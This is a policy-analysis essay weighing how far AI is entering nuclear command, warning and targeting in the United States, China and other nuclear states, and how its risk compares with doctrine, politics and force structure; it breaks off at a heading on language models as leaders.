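Skeptics can reasonably reply that presidents have never seen an unfiltered picture. People can also distort information without AI. The selective data that Soviet officials fed into the KGB's VRYAN program contributed to the 1983 war scare, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Better software might have corrected some of that bias by drawing on sources the officials ignored.

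This reply shows that filtering by AI is not a new kind of danger, but it doesn't show that a president can question an AI filter as easily as a human one. A president can ask an adviser how she knows something, and can hear a second adviser disagree. If both advisers have read the same model's summary, their agreement is little evidence that the summary is right, and they may not be able to explain why the model left a report out. The problem is worse when the president has only minutes to ask questions.

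Governments could write rules requiring a warning channel that doesn't pass through the model, a display of the original sensor readings beside the model's conclusions, and tests of whether officers still notice deliberate errors. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean little unless governments turn the general principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems ahead of the necessary safety frameworks. The British and French promise comes closest to covering the problem because it mentions the actions that inform a decision, though the "involvement" it promises could mean no more than an officer reading the model's answer aloud.

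In countries that accept and obey them, the rules remove the risk that software will launch nuclear weapons without human involvement. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, made none of the national pledges described here. The rules also allow a leader to delegate launch authority in advance, as both superpowers did during the Cold War. They protect least against a launch that a president orders in good faith because his officers believed a false warning.

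## What nuclear-armed states are actually building

A government could build machine learning into missile warning or war planning without breaking any rule about who orders a launch. Skeptics predict that nuclear forces will be slow to do this and will keep any AI they adopt well away from the decision to launch. American officers have talked publicly about their plans since 2024, and Chinese military units have published thousands of requests to suppliers. That is enough evidence to check the prediction for the United States and China, but there is much less for the other seven nuclear-armed states.

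It helps to grade each program by its progress and by its distance from the launch decision. The stages of progress are a stated aim, which is something an official wants; a funded program, which has money or staff; a prototype, which is being tested; and a fielded system, which is in ordinary use. A use is close to the decision if the president, or the officers advising him in a crisis, would see the software's output. It is at middle distance if the output goes into intelligence or plans that people review beforehand, and far if the software only keeps equipment and networks running. Software that transmits the launch order acts after the decision. If the skeptics are right, fielded systems should be far from the decision, and close uses should still be stated aims.

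Experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 assumed that AI was already in some components of NC3, although the summary of their discussion does not identify which ones. They sorted the uses into eight kinds: weapons research, monitoring, advice to leaders, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and the direction of forces. The summary presents monitoring, which includes combining data from many sensors, as a current use of AI, and most of the others as things AI "may" do.

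### Strategic Command's statements

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, included a short section on AI, under a heading shared with cybersecurity, in his March 2025 testimony to the Senate. He wanted "tailored incorporation" of AI and machine learning in the defence of NC3 networks. He wrote that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification. He thought new digital engineering tools could help "bridge the gap" towards using AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Since he still saw a gap, most of that architecture probably did not use machine learning in early 2025.

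In its 2026 posture statement, Strategic Command calls AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission, which is much stronger language than "tailored incorporation". Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken similarly. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he named AI and machine learning, along with information warfare and precision strike, as three trends changing the strategic environment, and argued that the department must adopt AI to gain an advantage in decisions. At the August 2026 symposium that Salem covered, he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the jobs the Pentagon is doing while it replaces its nuclear forces.

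None of these remarks identifies a specific system. A command whose network defenders and image analysts rely on machine learning could fairly call AI integral, even if officers in a missile attack conference worked exactly as they had ten years earlier. The change in wording is good evidence of what the command's leaders want, but it only weakly indicates which tools their staff use.

Strategic Command's staffing is slightly better evidence because it indicates a funded activity. *Martin R. Apprich* (2026), a speaker's biography from South Dakota State University, identifies Apprich as the chief data scientist and a branch head at Strategic Command's Command Data and AI Center. He earlier led work on mathematical models that predict levels of military and strategic risk. Such models might not use machine learning, and they would inform assessments moderately removed from a launch decision.

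### Cyber defence, maintenance and message routing

The best-documented use is defending NC3 networks against intruders. Congress directed Strategic Command to run a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Cotton described as a standard way to monitor the networks from individual sites up to the whole enterprise. It should work with different makes of hardware and the analytic tools already in NC3, and the command will tailor it to each site and platform. Such monitoring records network traffic so that software or an analyst can notice unusual activity. Cotton discussed the pilot directly after his hopes for AI, but he did not write that the pilot uses machine learning.

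That makes the pilot a prototype, with AI as a stated aim. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, already uses machine learning to help detect intrusions into its networks. These systems are far from the launch decision, as a skeptic would expect.

Intrusion-detection software could still affect a crisis. An officer who has just heard that hackers are inside the command network may take the next ambiguous radar track more seriously, because an enemy planning a nuclear strike would have good reason to attack that network first. A false intrusion alarm could therefore make a false missile warning more believable, even if the software has no effect on the warning system itself. An automatic response that disconnected a terminal at the wrong moment could also delay a valid order. A cautious designer could reduce both dangers by limiting the software to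 giving advice and telling officers how often it is wrong.

The use of AI for maintenance is at an earlier stage. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covered a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers at a symposium that year. Colonel Ryan Rose, who worked on military communications for the Space Force, proposed using historical data to predict faults in NC3 equipment, plan upgrades and avoid unexpected interruptions. She described what AI tools could do, so this is a stated aim.

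At the same event, Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command said he wanted AI to help after the launch decision, by choosing the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said signals would be going "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and a human operator could not tell which were safe.

Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, because if someone corrupts the data, nobody can tell whether the AI's output is right. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since it is unclear how an operator who cannot judge which path is safe would check the AI's choice. With the existing codes, a launch crew would still reject a forged order whatever path it took. The more likely failure is that a real order arrives late or not at all, which is a problem for positive control more than for preventing accidental war.

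### Missile warning and planning

Missile warning is closely tied to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* forecasts that AI will take a larger role "initially" in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, and only later in other areas. A skeptic would predict nearly the opposite order, with the sensitive uses last. But this is a forecast, and Cotton's testimony gives it little support. He listed missile warning and tracking among his modernisation priorities without connecting them to AI.

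Most of the programs now in use are older or more general. Early-warning sensors use simple AI, and NORAD has a tool called Pathfinder, but neither is evidence that a machine-learning model estimates the probability of a nuclear attack and passes the number to a threat conference.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the American government, was moving towards an AI-based program called ASPEN, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Director Outlines AI Effort For Warning Indicators*. ASPEN would look for changes in behaviour anywhere in the world and help the agency warn its customers. If it picked out unusual activity at a missile base, officers might hear about it before an infrared satellite could detect a launch. They would then already be expecting an attack as they watched the satellite and radar displays.

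Critics find their best American evidence in planning. In October 2024, Cotton said in a speech that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools, led by humans, for complex and urgent situations. A month later he explained their purpose with an imaginary conversation in which the president says what he wants done. Cotton has to reply that he will come back in a couple of hours with a way to do it. He would much rather ask for a couple of minutes and return with some options.

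This tool is in development and falls at the close end of the scale. Cotton contrasted it with the computer in the film *WarGames*, which runs a nuclear war plan by itself. He said his headquarters would never have a computer like that. He wanted help with intelligence products and with knowing the status of his forces, "not decision making, but planning efforts". TWZ reported both speeches.

Whether the faster plan is safer depends on what people did during the two hours. They use some of that time to find out which bombers are ready and which submarines can receive a message, and a president loses nothing if software does this in seconds. They may use some of it to object that an option is unwise. If the software cuts that time too, the president gets options that nobody has challenged. The uses Cotton named are for the first kind of work, finding out what is available.

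His example also applies to only some crises. If an attack leaves the president 15 minutes, he has to choose among existing options because a new plan takes hours. Faster planning would matter more in a long conventional war, or after one side had used a single nuclear weapon, when the president may have time to ask for something new. A delay in those situations may also give diplomats time to work.

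In his 2025 testimony, Cotton repeated the American promise to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's nuclear decisions. The promise covers drafting options, but he did not say how much of the draft the human has to check.

### Satellite images and nuclear targets

Austin Long says machine learning already processes satellite images used for targeting. If he is right, AI has entered part of the nuclear enterprise with little debate.

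A 2024 speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), fits this account. He said the agency's analysts at Strategic Command had provided more than 27,000 nuclear targeting reports in the past year, or about 74 a day. Later in the speech, he described NGA Maven, the agency's part of a Pentagon AI project that began in 2017. It uses machine learning to detect and identify objects in images, and it directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Whitworth said it was already producing "large volumes" of detections for military users.

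Whitworth did not say that Maven's detections went into the nuclear reports. They probably did, because the same agency does both jobs, and SpaceNews reported that NGA was extending machine learning and computer vision across its entire analysis workflow. Whitworth also expected the amount of imagery and related data to at least triple within five to ten years, and said hiring could not solve the problem. NGA therefore has little reason to have people analyze nuclear targets without computer vision. Computer vision is fielded for targeting in general and probably used for nuclear targeting, at a middle distance from the decision.

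A model's error would pass through several people before it mattered. The model marks an object as a probable missile launcher. An analyst confirms it and writes a report, planners assign a weapon to it, and the result becomes part of an option that a president might see years later. People can catch a false detection at each step, but they are less likely to catch a launcher the model missed, because an analyst reviewing the images it flagged may never open the others.

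A mistaken target does not start a war, so this use of AI adds little of the risk that people worry about with missile warning. But it could mislead a government about what its weapons would achieve. If planners believe they have located 95% of an enemy's launchers and the true figure is 80%, a counterforce attack will look more attractive than it should. If the enemy has 200 launchers, 40 would survive instead of the 10 the planners expected.

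Maven is a problem for the skeptical view because the caution of nuclear organisations had little influence on it. The Pentagon set up Maven to bring AI into military work of every kind, and its output goes to many users. A nuclear planner may receive a report without knowing that a model selected the images the analyst looked at.

### The Air Force contract with Rhombus

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further, arguing that promises to keep humans in the loop distract from "left of launch" operations. These aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launchers. Its main example is Rhombus, a predictive software company advised by the retired general Stanley McChrystal. The magazine reports that Rhombus won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making in defence and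 national security.

The contract's description does not mention nuclear weapons. A headline value also doesn't show how much the Air Force has spent, because American agencies often announce a ceiling, the most they could order. Whitworth, for example, gave a combined ceiling of $490 million for two image-analysis contracts on the day bidding opened for one of them. Air Force budget documents could show how much it has ordered from Rhombus and which office paid. Unless someone matches the contract to a budget line for nuclear forces, it shows only that the Air Force buys predictive software for strategic decisions, not that it uses the software in nuclear command.

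The magazine also reports that Rhombus's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the software was predicting, and for rare events it could be very poor. Suppose a program with 78% accuracy examines 1,000 suspicious movements at missile bases, ten of which precede a launch. It would correctly flag about eight of those ten, but it would also flag about 218 of the 990 harmless movements, so only about one alarm in 29 would be right.

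Rhombus officials, by contrast, told Politico that their software had calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it could have looked like. The company has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the benefit it describes is real, and the same software could produce either result.

An older press report, *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, carried by the Defense Department information service DSIAC, described secret Pentagon research into AI of this kind. The research aimed to anticipate launches of nuclear-capable missiles and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The military was increasing its spending on the work, and the few public details were hard to find even for reporters looking for them.

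### Links with joint command networks

AI might also reach nuclear command through the networks that conventional forces use. *Left of Launch*, an article on AI and nuclear forces from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that as conventional forces adopt AI, people may underestimate the consequences for nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

Strategic Command is bringing nuclear and conventional planning together. Cotton described a two-year test of "conventional nuclear integration" with seven regional and functional commands, the Joint Staff, the Army, the Air Force and the Navy. The test is meant to produce a procedure for developing options that combine nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Planners would prepare these options in peacetime, refine them in a crisis and be able to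 carry them out in combat.

Cotton did not mention AI in this part of his testimony, but some of the commands involved already use it. Whitworth said that people had begun to ask whether the Maven Smart System, which displays Maven's detections with other military data, amounted to the Pentagon's long-planned joint command network. If a regional command chooses its conventional targets with Maven and then contributes them to a combined option, machine learning will have shaped part of a nuclear plan without any nuclear organisation having to approve its use.

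This is an inference from two programs that officials described separately, and it deserves less weight than what they said about either one. It would not hold if the two programs' data were kept strictly separate. Still, a combined nuclear and conventional option is only as reliable as its least reliable part, so nuclear planners would need to know how conventional planners had produced their part.

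| American use | Progress | Distance from the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defending NC3 networks | Monitoring prototype; machine learning fielded at Global Strike Command | Far |
| Predicting faults in NC3 equipment | Stated aim | Far |
| Routing launch orders | Stated aim | After |
| Finding objects in satellite images | Fielded; probably used for nuclear targeting | Middle |
| Warning from changes in behaviour (ASPEN) | Stated aim | Middle |
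| Rhombus platform | Funded; nuclear use unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Missile warning | Simple AI fielded; larger role forecast | Close |
| Decision support for planning | In development | Close |

### Is nuclear AI taking a back seat?

The best support for the skeptical view from specialists who are not skeptics came in June 2026, when War on the Rocks (2026) asked Scharre and Depp whether nuclear AI was a priority for the Pentagon. They answered that it was "clearly taking a back seat". They said some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was focused on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

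This agrees with most of the table. It is also compatible with Strategic Command's word "integral", because a single command can give high priority to something the department as a whole ranks low.

In the ChinaTalk conversation, a former official recalled that people who work on nuclear weapons gave AI low priority because they were busy with other problems, including late and expensive modernisation programs, the question of how many weapons the country needs, and pressure from China and Russia on American allies. Nobody in that account had examined AI and found it too dangerous. This matters for any forecast, because an organisation that neglects a technology because it is busy may take it up quickly once a commander asks for it, or once it promises to relieve the other problems.

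Whether "back seat" is accurate also depends on what counts as a nuclear operation. Intelligence analysis and planning are two of the areas where Scharre and Depp found the department most active, and nuclear forces rely on both. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast was more pessimistic and saw AI increasingly encroaching on the wider nuclear architecture. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because "back seat" describes only specifically nuclear programs, while the speaker included everything around them.

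### China's requests to suppliers

China publishes very little about its nuclear command, but its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their requests to companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 9,000 of these requests.

The requests were from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers found those related to AI by combining keyword searches with a language model, which also translated each document and extracted the main details. They then read a large subset and checked the translations against the original Chinese. Their broad definition of AI included data systems, robotics and virtual reality as well as language and vision models. For this study they focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence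 and targeting. They did not count requests by type, because many documents were vague or covered several tasks.

Several requests were for software that would help commanders understand a crisis. The PLA wanted to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One request was for a system to predict how certain types of events would develop, and another was for help planning operations in response to major international events. Probasco and her colleagues write that the PLA hopes such systems will compensate for weaknesses it sees in its officers. That motive is more worrying than Cotton's wish to save time, because an officer whose superiors doubt his judgment is in a poor position to overrule the software they bought to improve it.

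Yuan (2026), in a policy brief on Chinese views of military AI, finds similar hopes that generative AI will proactively produce information for decisions and help commanders follow a changing battlefield. Such software would be at middle distance from a nuclear decision in peacetime, but it could be close in a war over Taiwan if the information it produced reached the leaders who control China's nuclear weapons.

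Probasco and colleagues describe PLA requests covering command, targeting, sensing, communications and cyber operations, but none of these requests concerns nuclear command. Restraint, which a skeptic might infer, is only one possible explanation. The researchers could use only unclassified documents, and they found no request for a major weapon system of any kind, although China was certainly building some. The PLA also aimed many of the requests at companies that had never worked for it, and such companies are unlikely to supply the software behind a nuclear launch order.

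Finding no sign of a program in open requests proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is putting machine learning into its nuclear command. If such a program had only a 5% chance of appearing in open requests, finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate to 29%. If it had a 50% chance of appearing, the estimate should fall to about 18%.

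The right figure is probably nearer the lower one, but it may not be tiny. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly the PLA asked for sensitive things, including software to find submarines, interfere with satellite communications and make deepfakes. A military that advertises for those might also reveal a nuclear project. The lack of nuclear requests is therefore slight evidence of restraint in nuclear command, though it doesn't indicate whether the PLA is cautious with AI elsewhere.

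The study gives skeptics less support on speed. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many prototypes and expected some to fail. A follow-up, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes a request for a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. The system would use DeepSeek, a Chinese family of commercial language models. Although the requests do not show which projects succeeded or whether any unit adopted the results, they show that the PLA buys software far faster than the United States buys nuclear radios, at least for work outside nuclear command.

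### The other seven states

Perimeter's current software is unknown. Russia's best-known new program is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which is still a prototype. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it. Poseidon is meant to cross an ocean, so it has to steer itself for long periods out of contact with its operators. It would do this only after the decision to launch, and ordinary programmed navigation might be enough. Poseidon shows that Russia will put a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, which many American officers would resist, but it doesn't show who or what would decide to launch it.

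Britain and France have said more about their policy than about their equipment. Their promise to keep human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision implies that they have thought about software in warning and planning, but doesn't show whether they have any such software. Both could be using machine learning for maintenance or intelligence, as the United States does, and would have good reasons to keep the details secret.

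Israel is a leading user of AI in conventional targeting, and Probasco and colleagues list its Gospel and Lavender systems among the military decision-support tools now in use. Israel does not acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons, so nothing reliable is known about the software that would support them. Its conventional targeting shows that it is willing to use AI in war and has the skill to use it in nuclear planning, but outsiders can only guess whether it treats nuclear weapons differently.

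Neither India nor Pakistan has published evidence that would let outsiders assess any AI program in its nuclear command. The Rhombus story is about an American company watching Pakistani bases, so it is not evidence of what Pakistan's own officers use.

North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces is the most alarming public text from any of these states. It provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. A standing order to missile officers would satisfy the law just as well as the machine that "automatically" suggests, and would be much easier for North Korea to arrange. The law states an aim that closely concerns the launch decision, but there is no public evidence of any software to carry it out.

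### Pace, place and secrecy

Skeptics are right that specifically nuclear programs move slowly, but intelligence agencies and conventional commands move several times faster, and nuclear planners use what they produce. Maven began in 2017 and was producing detections in large volumes by 2024. Over roughly the same period, the nuclear radio terminals that Boeing first won a contract for in 2002 were still in testing and installation. Cotton's decision-support tools were in development in October 2024, and the progress that Scharre and Depp mentioned twenty months later was in cyber defence.

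AI has therefore advanced furthest in uses that fall between maintenance and the launch decision, in work on the images and reports that people study before a crisis. The American record shows no AI close to the launch decision, contrary to what some critics expect. But the targeting reports describe uses beyond maintenance, where some skeptics expect AI to remain. Rules are also weakest for these intermediate uses, because most rules concern the launch decision, and nuclear certification is least likely to apply to them.

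Governments most heavily classify the uses of AI closest to a launch decision, so the public record will make AI look further from that decision than it is. But officers and companies have reasons to exaggerate. A general who tells a conference that his command will lose without AI may be asking for money, and a company that claims to predict wars is looking for customers. Several stated American aims may never become programs.

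Secrecy also makes it easier to discover that a state has put machine learning into its warning system than to confirm that it hasn't. A single leaked contract could reveal its use, but even many searches that find nothing couldn't rule it out. Governments could make non-use easier to confirm without revealing how to attack their systems. For example, the United States could say whether the output of any machine-learning model reaches officers in a missile attack conference, and whether satellite and radar data pass through the same model before reaching them.

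## How AI compares with doctrine, politics and force structure

Even if governments have secretly put AI closer to the launch decision than the public record shows, a skeptic could rely on the fourth premise, that other causes of nuclear war are much larger. On this view, governments fight over territory, allies and survival, and they turn to nuclear weapons when their doctrine and forces make waiting seem dangerous. Software might rush or confuse a decision without causing the dispute behind it.

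### Technology as a means to political ends

The main academic support for this premise is *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), in which the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined whether new technology makes wars escalate. She studied three Cold War cases and found little evidence that technology was the main cause of escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. Technology was more often an "intervening variable", a link between a cause and its effect. Leaders decided to threaten or escalate for political or military reasons, then used or sought technology to carry out the decision.

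One of Talmadge's cases is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack. According to *The People Behind the Guns*, a South Asian Voices commentary on her article, NATO made this threat while the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary, and policymakers were becoming more cautious by the time the weapons were good enough, at least in theory. If technology drove escalation, NATO's threats should have grown as its weapons improved. Instead, Talmadge wrote, "technologies and intentional escalatory threats moved in opposite directions".

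This is good evidence that NATO's own weapons did not set its strategy, but weaker evidence that technology in general did not matter, because Soviet weapons were improving too. Threatening massive retaliation became much less attractive once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. So although politics explains why NATO made the threat in 1954, Soviet technology helps explain why NATO's leaders later grew wary of it.

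Talmadge, Todd Sechser and Neil Narang edited the journal issue in which her article appeared. They argued in their introduction that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict" (quoted in Grauer 2020, *Article Review 137*). They expected emerging technologies to have varied and even contradictory effects, which is a more cautious claim than saying the effects will be small.

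Two crises between India and Pakistan fit Talmadge's argument because new technology was not the reason for the fighting in either one. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil area of Kashmir the next year. South Asian Voices points out that Pakistan was using an old operational plan to pursue political aims that predated the weapons. In 2019, India bombed a target inside Pakistan even though it lacked the more advanced Rafale fighters that its prime minister later said he had missed.

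The same commentary raises an objection. India and Pakistan are neighbours with frequent border clashes, and Pakistan is the weaker power. A modest improvement in India's air defence or missile submarines could make Pakistan fear that India might strike first and survive Pakistan's retaliation. Technology might therefore have a more independent effect there than it had between Washington and Moscow.

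The larger problem for skeptics is that "intervening" describes where a cause acts, not how large its effect is. If an angry driver crashes into a wall, his anger explains why he was driving badly, but the car's speed may determine whether his passenger lives. Singer also thinks AI acts through people, but he doesn't conclude that its effect is small.

Talmadge's evidence also covers only part of the danger. Her article is about escalation after a war has begun, so it doesn't address false warnings in peacetime. In *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a talk at Stanford, she reported a preliminary finding that when technology contributed to escalation, policymakers had usually intended it to, and mistakes or accidents were seldom responsible. That is reassuring about the past, but critics of AI in missile warning fear mistakes most. None of the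 past cases ended in nuclear war, so they cannot show how a crisis that did would differ.

Grauer liked the journal issue but objected that its contributors mostly studied each technology alone, although armed forces will use them together. Kroenig complained that studies of new technology and nuclear strategy too often neglect the geopolitical setting. Both criticisms suggest that AI's effect depends on the technologies used with it and the politics around it.

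### The training tape of 1979

On 9 November 1979, a training tape caused NORAD's computers to display a Soviet missile attack. This false alarm is a useful test of Talmadge's argument because it was an accident. The danger depended on the technical fault, the procedure for checking warnings, and US-Soviet relations.

The fault had no political cause, since the tape would have produced the same picture however well Carter and Brezhnev got along. This is an exception to the pattern Talmadge found, in which leaders use technology to carry out a decision they have already made.

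The procedure stopped the fault before it reached the president because officers could check the display against the satellites and radars, which were not detecting an attack.

The political setting also helped. Students in Tehran had seized the American embassy five days earlier, so the United States was in a crisis with Iran rather than the Soviet Union. Relations with Moscow were getting worse, but Soviet troops did not enter Afghanistan until late December. An officer looking at the screen had little reason to expect an all-out Soviet attack that morning.

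If the same tape had run during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers would have been expecting an attack, and some might have looked for reasons to believe the display. Any rise in American alert levels would also have looked more threatening to Moscow. Even in the calm of 1979, officers without independent sensors would have had only the display to judge by. Either change would have made the same fault more dangerous, but without the fault there would have been no alarm in any of these settings.

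The skeptic can reasonably say that politics would have made the largest difference to how people responded. But Stanislav Petrov doubted his warning system in 1983, when relations were much worse, so tension does not guarantee that people will believe a false alarm. AI could also affect two of the three factors. A model could produce the false picture, and it could weaken the check on that picture if it processed data from both kinds of sensor.

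Pranay Vaddi, senior director for arms control at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, told ChinaTalk that false alarms and accidents like those of the Cold War are now much harder to produce, though still possible. He credited decades of work on nuclear controls and weapon design. He also said that AI could create new ways for the system to fail, and the safeguards developed after 1979 may not suit them.

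### Launch plans, treaties and arsenals

Three current factors could well affect nuclear war risk more than AI does: options to launch under attack, the end of New START, and the growth of China's arsenal.

Under a policy of launch under attack, a false warning can start a war. If a president instead waits until weapons have exploded, it will become clear that the warning was false when nothing lands. Shanahan notes that launch on warning can leave leaders only minutes to decide, whereas in other scenarios they may have days or weeks.

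Nobody has measured how much the option to launch on warning adds to the risk of nuclear war. Doing so would require knowing how often a convincing false alarm reaches a president and how likely the president is to order a launch in response, but the public record contains only a few serious false alarms and no launches. There is still a logical case for ranking this option above AI as a source of risk, because a decision never to launch on warning would remove most of the danger from a false alarm, whether it came from a faulty warning program or a training tape.

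New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and gave each side information about the other's forces. Without limits or reliable data, planners may assume the worst about the other side's future arsenal and ask for more weapons. This would take years to have much effect and would not push anyone to launch on a particular day.

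Analysts can count warheads after a treaty ends, but they have not measured how its end changes the probability of war. Comparing the risk before and after expiry is also difficult because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty was already providing much less information when it expired. Bad relations were partly responsible for the treaty's end, so blaming its expiry for everything that follows would count the effect of those relations twice.

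China's growing arsenal could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. A larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, which should make Chinese leaders more willing to wait out a doubtful warning. But if they put many of the new missiles in fixed silos and plan to fire them before an attack arrives, they will rely more on their warning system. American leaders may also want more weapons to deter China and Russia at the same time. Estimates of how many warheads China has are fairly good, but they don't show whether the growth makes nuclear war more or less likely, let alone by how much.

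AI could plausibly change the risk of nuclear war too, and nobody has measured its effect either. The claim that the other factors are "much larger" is therefore a judgment about four unmeasured effects. It may well be right, since political crises have brought nuclear powers close to war and machine learning has no comparable record. But machine learning is new to this work, so a short record without disasters is weak evidence about its effect over the next thirty years.

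Skeptics can also cite the priorities of people in government. Vaddi, a former official, recalled that nuclear specialists gave AI low priority because they were busy with other problems. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI at the White House, recalled on the same programme that Pentagon officials found it odd when, in 2021, he proposed a rule against AI making nuclear decisions. He thought the sentence on human control got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the officials had "bigger fish to fry".

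These recollections are good evidence of what officials paid attention to, but they are not a ranking of the causes of nuclear war. A delayed missile program can take up an official's whole week without making war more likely. Vaddi also said most nuclear policy people did not understand why AI would change much, and admitted that he could not keep up with McGuire on what AI can do. McGuire says the subject is now treated as a high-level risk.

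### When causes multiply

The main objection to the fourth premise is that these causes multiply each other's effects. If they do, AI has no fixed share of the risk that a skeptic could call small. This table gives invented probabilities that nuclear war begins in a particular month, depending on whether there is a crisis and whether AI makes a serious error.

| | No AI error | AI error |
|---|---|---|
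| Calm month | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Crisis month | 1% | 5% |

An AI error multiplies the risk by five in both rows. In a calm month this adds 0.04 percentage points, while in a crisis it adds 4 points, a hundred times as much. We therefore can't say how much risk an AI error adds without knowing when it happens.

The risk also can't be split into separate shares for AI and politics. In the worst case, which combines a crisis with an AI error, the risk is 5%. Without the AI error it would be 1%, so the error seems to account for 80% of the danger. Without the crisis it would be 0.05%, so the crisis seems to account for 99%. These shares add up to 179% because most of the danger requires both causes. A skeptic who attributes 99% of the danger to politics therefore can't conclude that AI accounts for only the remaining 1%.

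We can still calculate AI's average effect, as in the earlier 30-year example, but we need to know how often errors and crises coincide. Suppose a crisis occurs in 2% of months, or about one month in four years, and AI makes a serious error in 1% of months. If the errors happen at random, they raise the average risk by only 4%, which fits the skeptical view well. If the same number of errors all happen during crises, they raise the average risk by 134%, even though the AI is no less accurate.

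Errors could easily cluster in this way, for example in a warning model that takes an adversary's readiness into account. An enemy is also more likely to feed a model false data during a confrontation, and unfamiliar conditions could cause errors. The multiplier may also be larger in a crisis. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published by the Texas National Security Review, new technology may upset officials' expectations and routines during a crisis, when people and organisations are already near their limits.

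This objection weakens the claim that AI's effect must be small, but not the skeptic's case for working on political relations first. In the example, preventing the crises would remove most of the risk with or without AI, and would make any remaining AI errors less dangerous.

### How experts responded to a rival's AI

Experiments can vary the software while keeping the crisis the same. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tried something close to this in early 2023, when it held two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the results.

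Every player made decisions for Green State, a fictional nuclear power. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same information about the crisis and the military balance. One group also learned how far Purple had adopted AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how its government and military were using it.

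Purple followed a secret script that grew more violent over three rounds. The first round was a crisis short of war. In the second, Purple fired missiles at bases in Orange State, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four military advisers from Green. In the third, it attacked Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players chose their responses from a menu and rated the escalation risk from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

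The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the nuclear risk or in the average forcefulness of their first response. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. CSIS took these results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

That conclusion goes too far because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they were told about it. The exercise can show whether knowing about a rival's AI changes people's decisions, but not whether the AI itself does. CSIS acknowledges that future exercises should include a rival without AI, along with more players and more people from outside the United States.

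The lack of a difference is hard to interpret because the sample was small. If the 29 players were split almost evenly between the two groups, the exercise had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about one standard deviation. With a difference that large, the average player in one group would see more risk than about 84% of the other group. AI could have a smaller but still important effect on how people judge nuclear risk, and this exercise would probably miss it.

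The groups differed significantly only after the large conventional attack, when players who did not know how Purple used AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. Some argued that they should escalate to de-escalate. Better-informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out. This difference is a problem for the skeptical view, because heavier conventional attacks on a nuclear rival are a likely route to nuclear war. However, CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one of them reached the usual 5% significance threshold.

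The players at least had experience closer to that of a president's advisers than most experimental subjects do. But they faced no real danger, and none of them had to decide whether to trust an AI's advice, so the results do little to support the skeptics' case on automation bias. They do suggest that governments could usefully tell each other more about how they use AI in a crisis.

### Language models as leaders

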